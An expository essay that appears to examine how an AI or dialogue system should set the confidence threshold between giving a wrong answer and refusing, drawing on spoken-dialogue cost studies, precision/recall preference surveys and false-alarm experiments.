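Without a direct comparison of wrong answers and refusals, designers have to set thresholds by reasoning about costs. Designers of spoken dialogue systems, which converse by voice, faced this problem decades ago, because such a system must accept or reject its interpretation of the user's speech. According to *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007), a common rule of thumb was that a misunderstanding costs twice as much as a rejection, since the user needs at least one later turn to correct it.

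The general case for putting precision before recall has four premises:

1. A wrong answer that someone acts on does harm that appears later.
2. Withholding a right answer costs the user only a fallback, such as a web search or a call to an expert.
3. Users cannot cheaply check the answers they see.
4. Errors that users notice reduce later use of the system more than needless refusals do.

If all four premises hold, the system's false acceptances do more harm than its false rejections. Each premise has exceptions, and even when all four hold, a designer needs to know how many right answers to give up to avoid one wrong one.

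### Harm that appears later

Wu learned that his spraying plan was wrong only when his sesame was already dying. A smaller case comes from the CMU Communicator, Carnegie Mellon University's telephone system for planning air travel. *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation in the CMU Communicator* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2002) prints a call in which the system asked for the caller's name and recognized the answer as "Athens in Akron". It then asked which Athens the caller wanted to visit, and a few turns later the caller gave up and started again.

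The later harm from a false acceptance depends on how easily the user can undo the mistake. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) estimated this harm for a system that guided 16 people through a simulated city, by counting the extra syllables the user and the system had to speak. Accepting a misheard destination added about 262 syllables, because the user might walk to the wrong place before restating the goal. Skantze assumed that rejecting a correctly heard destination would add about 15 syllables.

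The system also asked users what they could see, to work out where they were. Skantze's formulas give much lower cost ratios for these descriptions. Wrongly accepting "mailbox" costs about 76 syllables and wrongly rejecting it about 56, because a mailbox narrows down the user's position so well that losing the information also adds many syllables. For a two-storey building, the figures are about 11 and 5. The cost ratio within this one system therefore ranged from about 1.4 to 17, and only some wrong answers do serious harm later.

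### What a withheld answer costs

A refusal does little harm only if the user has a good alternative. In the experiment with hedged medical answers, people did better without the AI than with its unhedged answers, so losing it would not have hurt them. But in the study of exaggerated confidence, the advice on paintings was much more accurate than the answers people gave on their own. Withholding correct advice would have left many of them with their own wrong answers.

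A serious problem for the argument is that a user who has to act anyway may make the mistake that the refusal was meant to prevent. A farmer who gets no answer about weeds may still spray, and may choose a worse product on his own. The student with a problem at 2 AM had no other source of help.

Needless refusals are also hard to count. The news covered Wu's loss, but if the app had refused to answer him during the previous year, nobody would have reported the good advice he missed. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) counts a missed benefit as a real loss. For example, a bank that refuses a legitimate card payment annoys a customer. When both mistakes lost the same amount, as in the betting game and the city photographs, overconfidence and underconfidence did roughly equal damage.

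### Whether users can check

Users who cannot check answers depend on the system to withhold wrong ones. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, language models that argued for a false answer were generally about as persuasive as models that argued for the true one. Arguments for the true answer were more persuasive only among participants who were already very confident in their own answer. Participants also relied heavily on the models' advice from the start.

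But those tasks made checking unusually hard. The researchers chose questions that people found difficult; in a preliminary test with two options per question, students got 47% right, no better than guessing. The researchers also told participants not to look anything up.

Many users can easily check an answer. A programmer can run the code, and a traveller can follow a link to the airline's policy. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer does ten times the harm of a needless refusal, but users catch nine in ten wrong answers with almost no effort. On average, a wrong answer then does about as much harm as a needless refusal. People who can dismiss a wrong result at a glance may even prefer a system that shows more wrong results.

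An easy check helps only if people make it. Skantze's system sometimes repeated what it had heard as part of its next sentence, so users could correct it. They knew what they had said, yet they left 82% of the mistakes uncorrected. Skantze suggests that they often did not realise these short repetitions were a chance to object, partly because the system's intonation did not make that clear.

### Errors, refusals and later use

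Confident errors lowered bets in the ETH game, and people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes were less likely to choose it. The argument also depends on needless refusals doing less damage than such errors, and the evidence for that is weak. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people liked refusals even less than wrong answers. An AI that refused only two questions and gave its reasons had an average satisfaction score of 3.21 out of 5 across all its replies, compared with 3.38 for an AI that never refused (p = 0.049).

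That difference is small, and it did not extend to people's overall rating of the AI. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which people thought systems that withheld uncertain predictions were as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction. They argue that user dissatisfaction alone does not justify making a system refuse less, especially in medicine, law or security, where a false answer can do far more harm than annoying a user.

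The experiment suggests that if users don't notice a system's errors, the system can lose more goodwill by refusing to answer than by guessing. It cannot show how refusals compare with errors that users discover.

The claim that users cannot check answers is also in some tension with the claim that errors drive them away. An error that nobody notices cannot reduce later use, and one that users notice before acting does less harm. A single error both harms users and reduces later use mainly when its consequences reveal it, as happened with Wu's dying seedlings.

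### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The cost ratio determines how confident a system should be before it shows an answer. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, and let one false rejection cost 1 unit, so that one false acceptance costs *k* units. Suppose for now that showing a right answer and withholding a wrong one cost nothing. Then:

- Showing the answer has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *k*, because it does harm only if it is wrong.
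- Withholding the answer has an average cost of *p* × 1, because the user loses something only if it was right.

Showing the answer is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *k* is less than *p*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the system should show any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If a false acceptance is twice as bad, the answer's chance of being right has to exceed 67%. If it is nine times as bad, the chance has to exceed 90%. These thresholds apply to the real chance of being right, which an inflated confidence score overstates.

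The table below shows how the total cost of each policy depends on *k* in the earlier example of 100 questions. The last column is for a system that never answers and so withholds all 80 right answers.

| Cost ratio *k* | No threshold (20*k*) | Low threshold (14*k* + 4) | High threshold (3*k* + 23) | Never answer (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 24.5 | 80 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 26 | 80 |
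| 1.73 | 34.5 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 80 |
| 5 | 100 | 74 | 38 | 80 |
| 20 | 400 | 284 | 83 | 80 |

The low and high thresholds cost the same when 14*k* + 4 = 3*k* + 23, so *k* = 19/11, or about 1.73. Above that ratio, the high threshold costs less. The ratio comes from the 30 answers that only the low threshold shows, of which 19 are right and 11 are wrong. On average, these answers have about a 63% chance of being right, which matches 1.73/2.73.

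A designer can therefore agree that a false acceptance costs more than a false rejection and still do better with the lower threshold. If it costs 1.5 times as much, the low threshold costs 25 units and the high one 27.5. If it costs more than 19 times as much, never answering would cost less than even the high threshold, because only 95% of the answers shown at that threshold are right.

The assumption that withholding a wrong answer has no cost needs care. Elkan criticises a table of costs supplied with a well-known dataset on bank loans. The table assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who would default, 1 to refusing someone who would repay and 0 to refusing someone who would default. But a bank that refuses a loan is in the same financial position whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the two refusals should cost the same. The table counted one cost as money lost and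 another as profit missed, instead of measuring both from the same baseline.

Similarly, users who get no answer need the fallback whether the withheld answer was right or wrong. Suppose the fallback takes 10 minutes and acting on a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes in all. Withholding the answer always takes 10 minutes, while showing it wastes 30 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average, so the two are equal when *p* is about 67%. The simple formula gives the same threshold if *k* is 2, which is the extra 20 minutes a wrong answer wastes compared with the fallback, divided by 10. Using the full 30 minutes instead makes *k* equal to 3 and raises the threshold to 75%, which is too high.

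Elkan's general rule gives all four outcomes a cost:

threshold = (FA − CR) / ((FA − CR) + (FR − CA))

FA and FR are the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection, and CA and CR are the costs of a correct acceptance and a correct rejection. When CA and CR are both zero, the rule reduces to *k*/(1 + *k*).

### A measurement from 134 telephone calls

Bohus and Rudnicky estimated these costs from real conversations instead of assuming them. They first reported the work in *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001) and described it more fully in their 2002 report. The Communicator gave each caller's utterance a confidence score, based on signs such as how many words it had recognised confidently and whether the reply fitted its question. It then accepted or rejected the utterance. After a rejection, it told the caller it had not understood and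 repeated its question.

The researchers expected false acceptances to do more harm than false rejections. They tested this on 134 dialogues containing 2,561 utterances, mostly from callers following one of four prepared travel scenarios. For each call, they calculated efficiency by subtracting the number of wrong items of information the system recorded from the number of right ones, then dividing by the number of turns. If a caller said "from Pittsburgh to Boston" and the system recorded "from Pittsburgh to Austin", it had one right item and one wrong one, for a net gain of zero.

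They then used linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others, to relate each call's efficiency to how often each kind of error occurred in it. A first version treated all false acceptances alike and gave them almost the same cost as false rejections (1.46 and 1.44). The researchers realised that this combined two different events. Sometimes the system accepted a misheard phrase and acted on wrong information. At other times it accepted a phrase but found nothing usable in it, and had to say it had not understood, much as it did after a rejection.

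Separating the two events raised the share of variation between calls that the model explained from 89% to 94%. The final model was:

efficiency = 0.42 + 0.63 × REC − 2.12 × FPC − 0.48 × FPNC − 1.33 × FN − 0.56 × TN

REC is the number of relevant items the caller expressed per turn, which allows for the fact that some callers pack more into a sentence. The other symbols stand for how often each of these outcomes occurred:

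| Outcome | Symbol | Cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance with information | FPC | 2.12 | 1.96 to 2.29 |
| False acceptance without information | FPNC | 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| False rejection | FN | 1.33 | 1.12 to 1.54 |
| Correct rejection | TN | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.70 |

If false acceptances with information rose from none to one turn in ten and nothing else changed, the model predicts that efficiency would fall by 0.21 items per turn, a large drop relative to the average of 0.71. In the model, a false acceptance with information lowered efficiency 1.6 times as much as a false rejection (2.12/1.33). When the researchers split the calls into two random halves, the ratio was about 1.2 in one half and 1.8 in the other, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

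Part of this ratio comes from how the efficiency measure scores mistakes. Accepting a wrong destination instead of the right one lowers the score by two, from +1 to −1, while rejecting the right one lowers it by one, from +1 to 0. A ratio of about two could therefore appear even if accepting a wrong item had no further consequences. The measure can also hide the time corrections take, because a turn in which the caller successfully restates the destination counts as a gain.

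Efficiency averaged 0.82 in calls where the caller completed the task and 0.57 in the others, so it is some indication of how well a call went. But models of task completion did not fit well, and only 35 calls had satisfaction ratings. The coefficients are therefore better evidence about the flow of information than about how callers felt or whether they would call again.

### Why the threshold hardly mattered

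Bohus and Rudnicky used the coefficients to calculate the total cost of errors at every confidence threshold from 0 to 1. To their surprise, it was nearly flat from 0 to 0.5, even though a false acceptance cost 1.6 times as much as a false rejection. A threshold of 0 means accepting everything, so removing the confidence check would hardly have reduced efficiency.

The researchers attribute this mainly to the system's design. Callers could overwrite a wrong item by giving the right one, without undoing anything first. The system also made few errors, taking in 166 wrong items and 1,983 right ones across all the calls. In calls with few errors, the best threshold was zero.

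The cost of correct rejections also weakens the case for a high threshold. Rejecting a misheard phrase cost 0.56 because the caller had to repeat it, so turning a false acceptance into a correct rejection saved 2.12 − 0.56 = 1.56. Including this cost lowers the break-even confidence from 2.12 / (2.12 + 1.33), or about 0.61, to 1.56 / (1.56 + 1.33), or about 0.54. It also lowers the effective cost ratio from 1.6 to 1.17.

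This calculation does not fully explain the flat curve, because rejecting a phrase with less than a 50% chance of being right should still have a slightly lower cost than accepting it. Many low-confidence phrases may have contained nothing usable, in which case accepting them (0.48) and rejecting them (0.56) had almost the same cost. The calls came from a system running at a threshold of 0.5, so the costs at lower thresholds are predictions. These predictions are more credible because the researchers checked that many of the calls had error rates similar to those expected at lower thresholds.

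They did not test their explanation by making errors harder to overwrite, but a later comparison supports the idea that repair matters. Bohus measured how misunderstandings and failures to understand affected callers' success in two other systems. A misunderstanding did about 2.6 times as much damage as a failure to understand in RoomLine, which reserved conference rooms, but only about 1.1 times as much in Let's Go! Public, which gave bus information in Pittsburgh.

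Bohus's likely explanation is that the bus system asked callers to confirm every item, so they could correct mistakes immediately. RoomLine did not always ask for confirmation, so mistakes could go unnoticed until they were harder to fix. Another difference is that the bus system's callers were members of the public with real journeys to make, often on noisy lines, while RoomLine's were study participants. Failures to understand also include phrases the system could not interpret, as well as those it rejected.

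### A different threshold for each question

If the cost of a mistake depends on how easily the user can repair it, one threshold for a whole conversation is unlikely to be the best choice. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, developed a method for setting the threshold according to the state of the dialogue, meaning roughly what the system has just asked. Bohus's thesis gives the details of its use with RoomLine, based on 449 calls by 46 people, all with a threshold of 0.3. The method has four steps:

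1. Sort the dialogue states into groups. RoomLine had 71 states, too many to analyse separately, so the researchers formed three groups by hand.
2. For each call, work out how many right and wrong items the system accepted per turn in each group.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate how much each kind of item affected the caller's chance of completing the task.
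4. Simulate different thresholds for each group and choose the one with the highest predicted success.

| The system has asked | Effect of a right item | Effect of a wrong item | *k*/(1 + *k*) | Best threshold found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open question ("How may I help you?") | +0.58 | −0.37 | 39% | 0 |
| A yes-or-no question | +3.39 | −0.62 | 15% | 0 |
| For a detail, such as a start time | +2.53 | −3.56 | 58% | 0.61 |

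The effects are changes in the log-odds of success. The fourth column shows the threshold that the simple formula gives for these effects, with the loss of a right item counted as the cost of a false rejection. A wrong item lowered the log-odds more than a right item raised them only for details such as dates and times, and for those the formula's threshold is close to the one from the simulation.

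The best threshold after an open question was zero because the confidence scores were often too low. Callers often answered in long sentences, which the system scored low even when it had recognized them correctly. At the original threshold, it wrongly rejected 17.4% of replies to open questions, compared with about 2% in the other two groups. The scoring model had been trained on earlier calls, in which long sentences were often requests the system could not handle. The method compensated for this underconfidence by ignoring the scores, although better calibration would have been more direct. After yes-or-no questions, nearly all scores were high, so any threshold up to about 0.6 gave similar results.

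Bohus projects that the three new thresholds would raise the share of successful calls from 82.75% to 87.16%, but did not test them with callers. The effects of wrong items after open and yes-or-no questions were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The results therefore suggest but do not establish that different questions need different thresholds, and the numbers apply only to RoomLine.

Skantze's calculations show that a system can also do better by asking for confirmation than by simply accepting or rejecting what it heard. If it heard "I want to go to an ATM", it could ask "An ATM?", which adds only a few syllables. With his figures, asking is the most efficient option when the chance that the system heard correctly is between about 47% and 96%. The system should reject what it heard below that range and accept it without asking above it.

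### From misheard speech to wrong answers

A caller knows which city they asked for, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually does not know the answer. "An ATM?" is a useful question because the user can answer it at once, whereas a chatbot that asked Wu whether fomesafen was safe for sesame would have learned nothing. The Communicator's errors did little harm largely because callers could correct them, so a wrong answer that the user cannot recognise should have a higher cost ratio than the Communicator's 1.6, other things being equal.

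A wrong destination in a flight search adds a turn or two to the conversation, as long as the caller corrects it before booking. But acting on a wrong answer can do damage outside the conversation, which the user cannot undo by correcting the system. Skantze's misheard destinations come closest to this, because the user might walk to the wrong place. Their cost ratio was about 17.

False rejections may also do more harm with chatbots than with speech systems. A caller whose words the system rejects can repeat them, and the system may well recognize them correctly the second time. A chatbot with low confidence in its answer may refuse again when the user repeats the question, so the user has to find another source or do without. If both mistakes do more harm with chatbots, the increases could partly offset each other, so the speech results don't establish even roughly the ratio of one harm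 to the other for a chatbot.

The coefficients apply best to tasks in which users can quickly recognise and reverse a mistake, such as asking for a change to a document they know well. For those tasks, designers could reasonably show more answers and rely on users to correct the wrong ones. The regression method is still useful for medical or farming advice, but instead of measuring efficiency within the conversation, researchers would have to follow users afterwards and record what they did after each answer or refusal and how it turned out.

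## When users of everyday software prefer precision and when recall

Bohus and Rudnicky estimated the harm of each kind of error from how telephone calls went. Other researchers have asked users which errors they would rather put up with. Much of this work concerns software that detects things, such as meeting requests or intruders. It makes a false acceptance when it reports something that isn't there (a false detection) and a false rejection when it fails to report something that is (a miss).

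### An email assistant that was wrong half the time

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, kept the number of errors constant and changed only the mix of false positives and false negatives. They built a copy of the Outlook inbox with an assistant that highlighted sentences it identified as meeting requests. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut that put the meeting in the calendar with the date and time filled in. If the assistant missed a request, the user had to spot it and enter the details by hand.

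Each participant dealt with 20 emails, using one of two versions.

| Version | Requests found | False detections | Misses | Other emails correctly ignored | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 38% | 71% |
| High precision | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 71% | 38% |

Both versions were right about 10 of the 20 emails, an accuracy of 50%. The researchers expected people to prefer high precision, as practitioners generally believed they did. Practitioners usually reasoned that false detections annoy users, while misses often go unnoticed. For example, users notice when a film recommender suggests a bad film, but they are unlikely to know about a good one it left out.

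The ratings from 325 participants went the other way.

| Version | Accuracy expected before use (0–10) | Accuracy perceived after use (0–10) | Acceptance before use (1–7) | Acceptance after use (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 7.61 | 7.09 | 5.81 | 5.65 |
| High precision | 7.50 | 5.75 | 5.68 | 5.12 |

On the accuracy scale, 10 means 100%. Acceptance combines five ratings, including whether people would use the assistant and whether they found it annoying. Both differences after use were statistically significant (p < 0.001). People thought the high-recall version was right about 71% of the time, although most of its highlights were wrong.

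Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a false detection was easier to recover from than a miss. A user could glance at a wrong highlight and ignore it, but a miss meant reading more carefully and scheduling the meeting by hand. Because the counts of false detections and misses are swapped between the two versions, the high-recall version saves effort whenever a false detection takes less work than a miss, however small the difference. So we can't tell from the ratings how much worse a miss was.

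The experiment did not vary how much effort it took to recover from an error, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. People with the high-precision version may also have given lower ratings partly because they had more meetings to schedule. Their version had 13 real requests, counting both those found and those missed, while the high-recall version had 7.

Disappointment also affected acceptance. Before starting, some participants saw a gauge showing 50% accuracy, examples of how the assistant made its decisions, or a slider for adjusting its threshold. With the high-precision version, acceptance averaged 5.23 among people who saw one of these and 4.56 among those who saw none. With the high-recall version, which had roughly met people's expectations, seeing one of these made no significant difference.

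### A weight for precision and recall

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, developed a survey to estimate users' preferences before anyone builds the software. People read a description of an application and rate how acceptable its accuracy would be in various scenarios. In one scenario, an electricity monitor tracks a clothes dryer that its owner used ten times. It reports eight uses correctly and attributes the other two to a different appliance. It also reports the dryer twice when something else was running. Its recall is 80% because it detected eight of the ten uses, and its precision is also 80% because eight of its ten dryer reports were right.

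The full survey has 16 scenarios, which combine four levels of precision with four levels of recall. From the ratings, the researchers estimate a weight, α, in this formula:

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

Only precision matters when α is 1, only recall matters when it is 0, and the two have equal weight at 0.5. Suppose one detector has 90% precision and 60% recall, and another has 60% precision and 90% recall. With α at 0.5, both score 0.73. With α at 0.30, the high-precision detector scores 0.68 and the high-recall one 0.80.

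| Application | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 |
| Tracker showing which room a colleague is in | 0.49 |
| Intruder alarm that sends the owner a text message | 0.30 in one group, 0.42 in another |
| Intruder alarm that calls the police | 0.53 |
| Rain forecast | 0.46 |

The two alarms are the most useful comparison because they detect intruders in the same way and differ only in what they do next. An unnecessary text message only makes the owner look at the phone, while an unnecessary call to the police is much harder to take back. The 24 people assigned to rate both alarms gave precision more weight when the alarm called the police, with a difference in α of 0.12 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22).

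Whether people valued precision above recall for the police alarm is less certain. The interval around 0.53 includes 0.5, and the model gives an 81% chance that the true value is above 0.5. The samples were also small. The first survey had 50 participants, 14 of whom did not finish. The two groups' estimates for the same text-message alarm differ by as much as the estimates for the two kinds of alarm.

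The rain estimate comes from 22 people rating forecasts for Seattle, and its interval (0.38 to 0.55) includes equal weighting of precision and recall. When Kay and colleagues asked directly, however, 88% said that unforecast rain was worse than a forecast of rain that never came.

Hypothetical ratings are an imperfect guide to real ones. Participants also rated the weather services they already used, and accuracy affected those ratings less than it affected ratings of the imagined scenarios. The model's predictions of the real ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Guessing the middle rating every time would have been off by 1.09, so the survey improved the predictions only slightly.

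The weight α is also not a cost ratio. In the dryer scenario, with α at 0.5, one more false report lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.76, but one more miss lowers it to 0.74. The miss lowers it more because it removes a correct report, which reduces both recall and precision. At that level of accuracy, α would have to exceed about 0.67 before a false report lowered the score more than a miss. A value of 0.53 for the police alarm therefore doesn't mean that people would rather miss an intruder than call the police needlessly.

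### How recovery costs shape the preference

Both studies fit the rule that people tolerate more of whichever error is easier to recover from. *XR Input Error Mediation for Hand-Based Input* (2023), a paper on headsets that recognise hand gestures, also found that users' preferences for handling recognition errors depend on the task and context.

Missed detections can take much more effort to fix than false ones. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, had 78 professional annotators mark every face in a set of videos so that software could blur the faces. Some worked alone, some with a "restrained" high-precision AI, and some with a "zealous" high-recall AI. An annotator could delete a false face from a whole video with two clicks, but adding a missing face meant drawing a box and adjusting it over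 many frames.

Marking a 30-second video took 1.05 hours by hand, 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 0.73 hours with the zealous one. People using the zealous AI also found more of the faces than those using the restrained one, although the zealous AI's suggestions were less accurate overall. Part of the advantage came from its face-tracking software, which Xu and colleagues had also designed to produce suggestions that people could correct easily. They note that the restrained setting could work better for a task in which false detections are harder to correct.

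False detections may also be easier to recognise in some tasks. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) compared versions of an AI that were each correct 75% of the time. People rejected wrong advice more often when it came from the version tuned to catch more true cases than from the version tuned to avoid false detections.

People can disagree about the same software, since some mind sorting through results more than others do. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) reports a diary study of an image-search tool whose new model returned fewer but closer matches. Most participants preferred it, and one said they valued "quality over quantity". Others liked the old model's longer lists because they offered more choice and a chance of a lucky find.

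### When the preferred setting is not the most useful one

Users' preference for a setting doesn't show that it helps them more. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021), 47 people corrected texts using two versions of a simulated spell-checker. Both versions made nine errors in each of the easier texts. The sensitive version marked all 13 misspellings but also nine correct words, while the other marked only three correct words but missed six misspellings.

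On those texts, the better editors left 30% fewer mistakes with the sensitive version, while the weaker editors did better with the other version. Perhaps false marks do little harm only when the editor can tell that they are false. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weaker editors did better with the sensitive version on the harder texts. The 35 people who stated a preference were not significantly more likely to choose the version that had worked better for them.

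Phone keyboards show a clearer conflict. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) compared showing word suggestions always, never or only when the keyboard's confidence was high enough. People preferred more frequent suggestions, which saved them keystrokes, but reading and using the suggestions slowed them down. Each glance takes so little time that users may not notice the total. They could also overlook the time lost to wrong highlights in an inbox, and their ratings of the email assistant would not show that loss.

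The video annotators' preferences did not match their results either. After trying both methods, those who had worked with an AI preferred manual annotation in several respects, although they had been faster and more accurate with the AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that using the AI had made some of them work to a higher standard than they would have chosen. The annotators were also paid by the hour, so they gained little from finishing sooner.

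### A chatbot answer that looks finished

If an email program wrongly highlights "Yesterday's meeting was good" as a request, anyone who reads the sentence can see the mistake. A chatbot's wrong answer looks complete, and the evidence against it is usually somewhere else. To recover, the user has to suspect a mistake, find the right answer and undo anything they have already done based on the wrong one.

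The recovery rule therefore favours precision for answers that are hard to check and undo, and recall for suggestions that people can judge at a glance, such as possible titles for an essay. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly limit their case for high recall to software that leaves the final decision to the user and makes false detections easy to dismiss, such as autocomplete. For cancer screening and other critical uses, they say designers should consider how serious each error's consequences are rather than how much work it causes.

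However, users can only weigh the costs they notice. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of fictional classifiers that decided whether shoppers were describing a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time but made mistakes on different kinds of sentence. Sentences were easy (one asked for pockets and a hood), difficult, or impossible to classify (one mentioned only buying something new and cheap).

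People thought a classifier was more accurate when it made its mistakes on harder sentences. If the same is true of chatbots, one that gets difficult questions wrong will seem better than one that makes as many mistakes on easy questions, even though users are less able to protect themselves from mistakes on difficult questions.

Users may not notice a missed meeting request, but a chatbot's refusal to answer is an obvious failure. This would help explain why participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers. The rule can still describe what users prefer if "cost" means the cost they perceive, but it is a poor guide to what serves them when they can't see the errors.

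Two papers also found that people's approval of an AI can diverge from its accuracy. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways for an AI to help people evaluate information, and the one that improved their accuracy most ranked third in preference. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that the assistants that best maintained accurate answers under pressure were not necessarily the ones users rated highest. It measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so it does not show that people would choose a less accurate answer.

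Designers can make errors easier for users to recover from. Kay and colleagues point out that a weak detector may be acceptable if its response is less burdensome, as with the text-message alarm. When a farming chatbot has low confidence in an answer, it could list possible products with links to the crops each one is approved for, instead of writing a complete spraying plan, though the links would help only farmers who opened them.

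### Accuracy at work and at home

People also say that accuracy matters more in some parts of their lives than in others. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) analysed online survey answers from 170 people, who rated how important it was that their AI tools provide accurate information or outputs, once for work and once for personal life.

| Importance of accuracy | At work | In personal life |
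|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| Very or extremely important | 67.0% | 32.9% |
| At least moderately important | 95.3% | 71.2% |
| Average rating (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.08 |

The difference between work and personal life appears at every level and also within individuals. Accuracy was extremely important to 29 people at work but not in personal life, while 3 people said the reverse. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that mistakes at work can damage a person's reputation or cost money, whereas mistakes at home are often easier to reverse. The survey had no question about the consequences of mistakes, so this explanation is untested.

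More respondents expected that losing their AI tools would significantly affect their personal life (34.1%) than their work (15.3%). People might accept lower accuracy in personal life because they would rather have an imperfect tool than none. But the question about personal life mentioned navigation and productivity apps, while the one about work referred only to "AI-powered tools", so respondents may have imagined losing much more in personal life.

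According to the paper, 14.0% of the 300 people surveyed did not answer the question about accuracy at work, and 14.3% did not answer the one about personal life. Even if no one skipped both, about 215 people should have answered both, not 170. The paper does not explain the difference. The data are also from September 2024, and people's expectations may have changed as AI systems have improved.

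"Extremely important" can't be converted into an acceptable error rate, because the survey left each person to decide what "accurate" meant. It also asked only about the information a tool provides, so a tool that rarely answered could meet the standard. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey gives a better idea of what people need before they trust an answer. Far more programmers trusted AI output when they could easily verify it than trusted it with important decisions. Neither survey asked how many useful answers people would give up to avoid a wrong one. Designers could find out by adapting the scenarios of Kay and colleagues to a specific task, with separate numbers for wrong answers and needless refusals.

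## False alarms, missed alarms and wrong advice

Alarm designers also have to choose which error to risk, and they usually accept more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) call this the fail-safe approach in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*. This approach can backfire if people hear so many false alarms that they ignore a real one, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

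Some experiments suggest that frequent false alarms do more harm than frequent misses. This supports putting precision before recall only if a false alarm is like a wrong answer and a missed alarm is like a withheld one. The second comparison is misleading, because people take a silent alarm to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is taking no precautions while the alarm is silent.

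In theory, compliance should depend on the alarm's precision, which is the share of alarms that signal a real problem, and reliance should depend on the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Suppose a smoke detector never misses a fire but often goes off because of burnt toast. Its owner has good reason to doubt the alarm but no reason to worry when it is silent. If another detector never gives a false alarm but misses some fires, its owner should leave at once when it sounds and watch the stove when it doesn't.

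People can also check an alarm before they respond. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang distinguish blind compliance, such as leaving a building as soon as the smoke detector sounds, from verified compliance, such as looking for smoke or fire first.

### An aid with 32 false alarms or 32 misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the theory with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. If the gauge's value left a safe range, this counted as a system failure, and the student had to press a key. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure, and learned after each trial whether their response had been correct.

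One group had no help with the gauge. The others had an aid that spoke the word "one" when it detected a failure. The aid was perfect for one of these groups, made 32 false alarms for another and missed 32 failures for the third. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Detection sensitivity | Response time, all failures (seconds) | Response time after a true alarm (seconds) |
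|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 | – |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 32 false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 2.04 | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| 32 misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 2.61 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Detection sensitivity measures how well people told failures from normal readings:

*d′* = *z*(share of failures reported) − *z*(share of normal trials reported as failures)

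Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who reported failures and normal trials equally often would score zero. People detected failures significantly less well with the false alarms than with the misses. The paper's rates of agreement with the aid imply that people judged about 82% of trials correctly with the false alarms and 89% with the misses.

The false alarms reduced compliance. People with the aid that gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as people with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they wrongly reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms. The misses did not reduce compliance, but they made people watch the gauge more closely, so that people overlooked only 5% of the failures the aid missed. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, an experiment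 on simulated baggage screening, also found that people responded to real targets faster with a miss-prone aid than with one prone to false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by tracking error on the joystick task during the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. Someone who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge then and concentrate on the joystick. Average error was 243 with the false alarms and 182 with the misses, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The false alarms therefore seemed to reduce reliance as well as compliance, which the theory does not predict. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not significant, but with eight people in one group and seven in the other, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

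Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm to performance overall, but their data support this for the gauge and not for the joystick. Both imperfect aids were also unusually bad, and neither improved on having no aid. Schuler and Yang cite an estimate that automation may not be worth using if it is right less than 70% of the time.

### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

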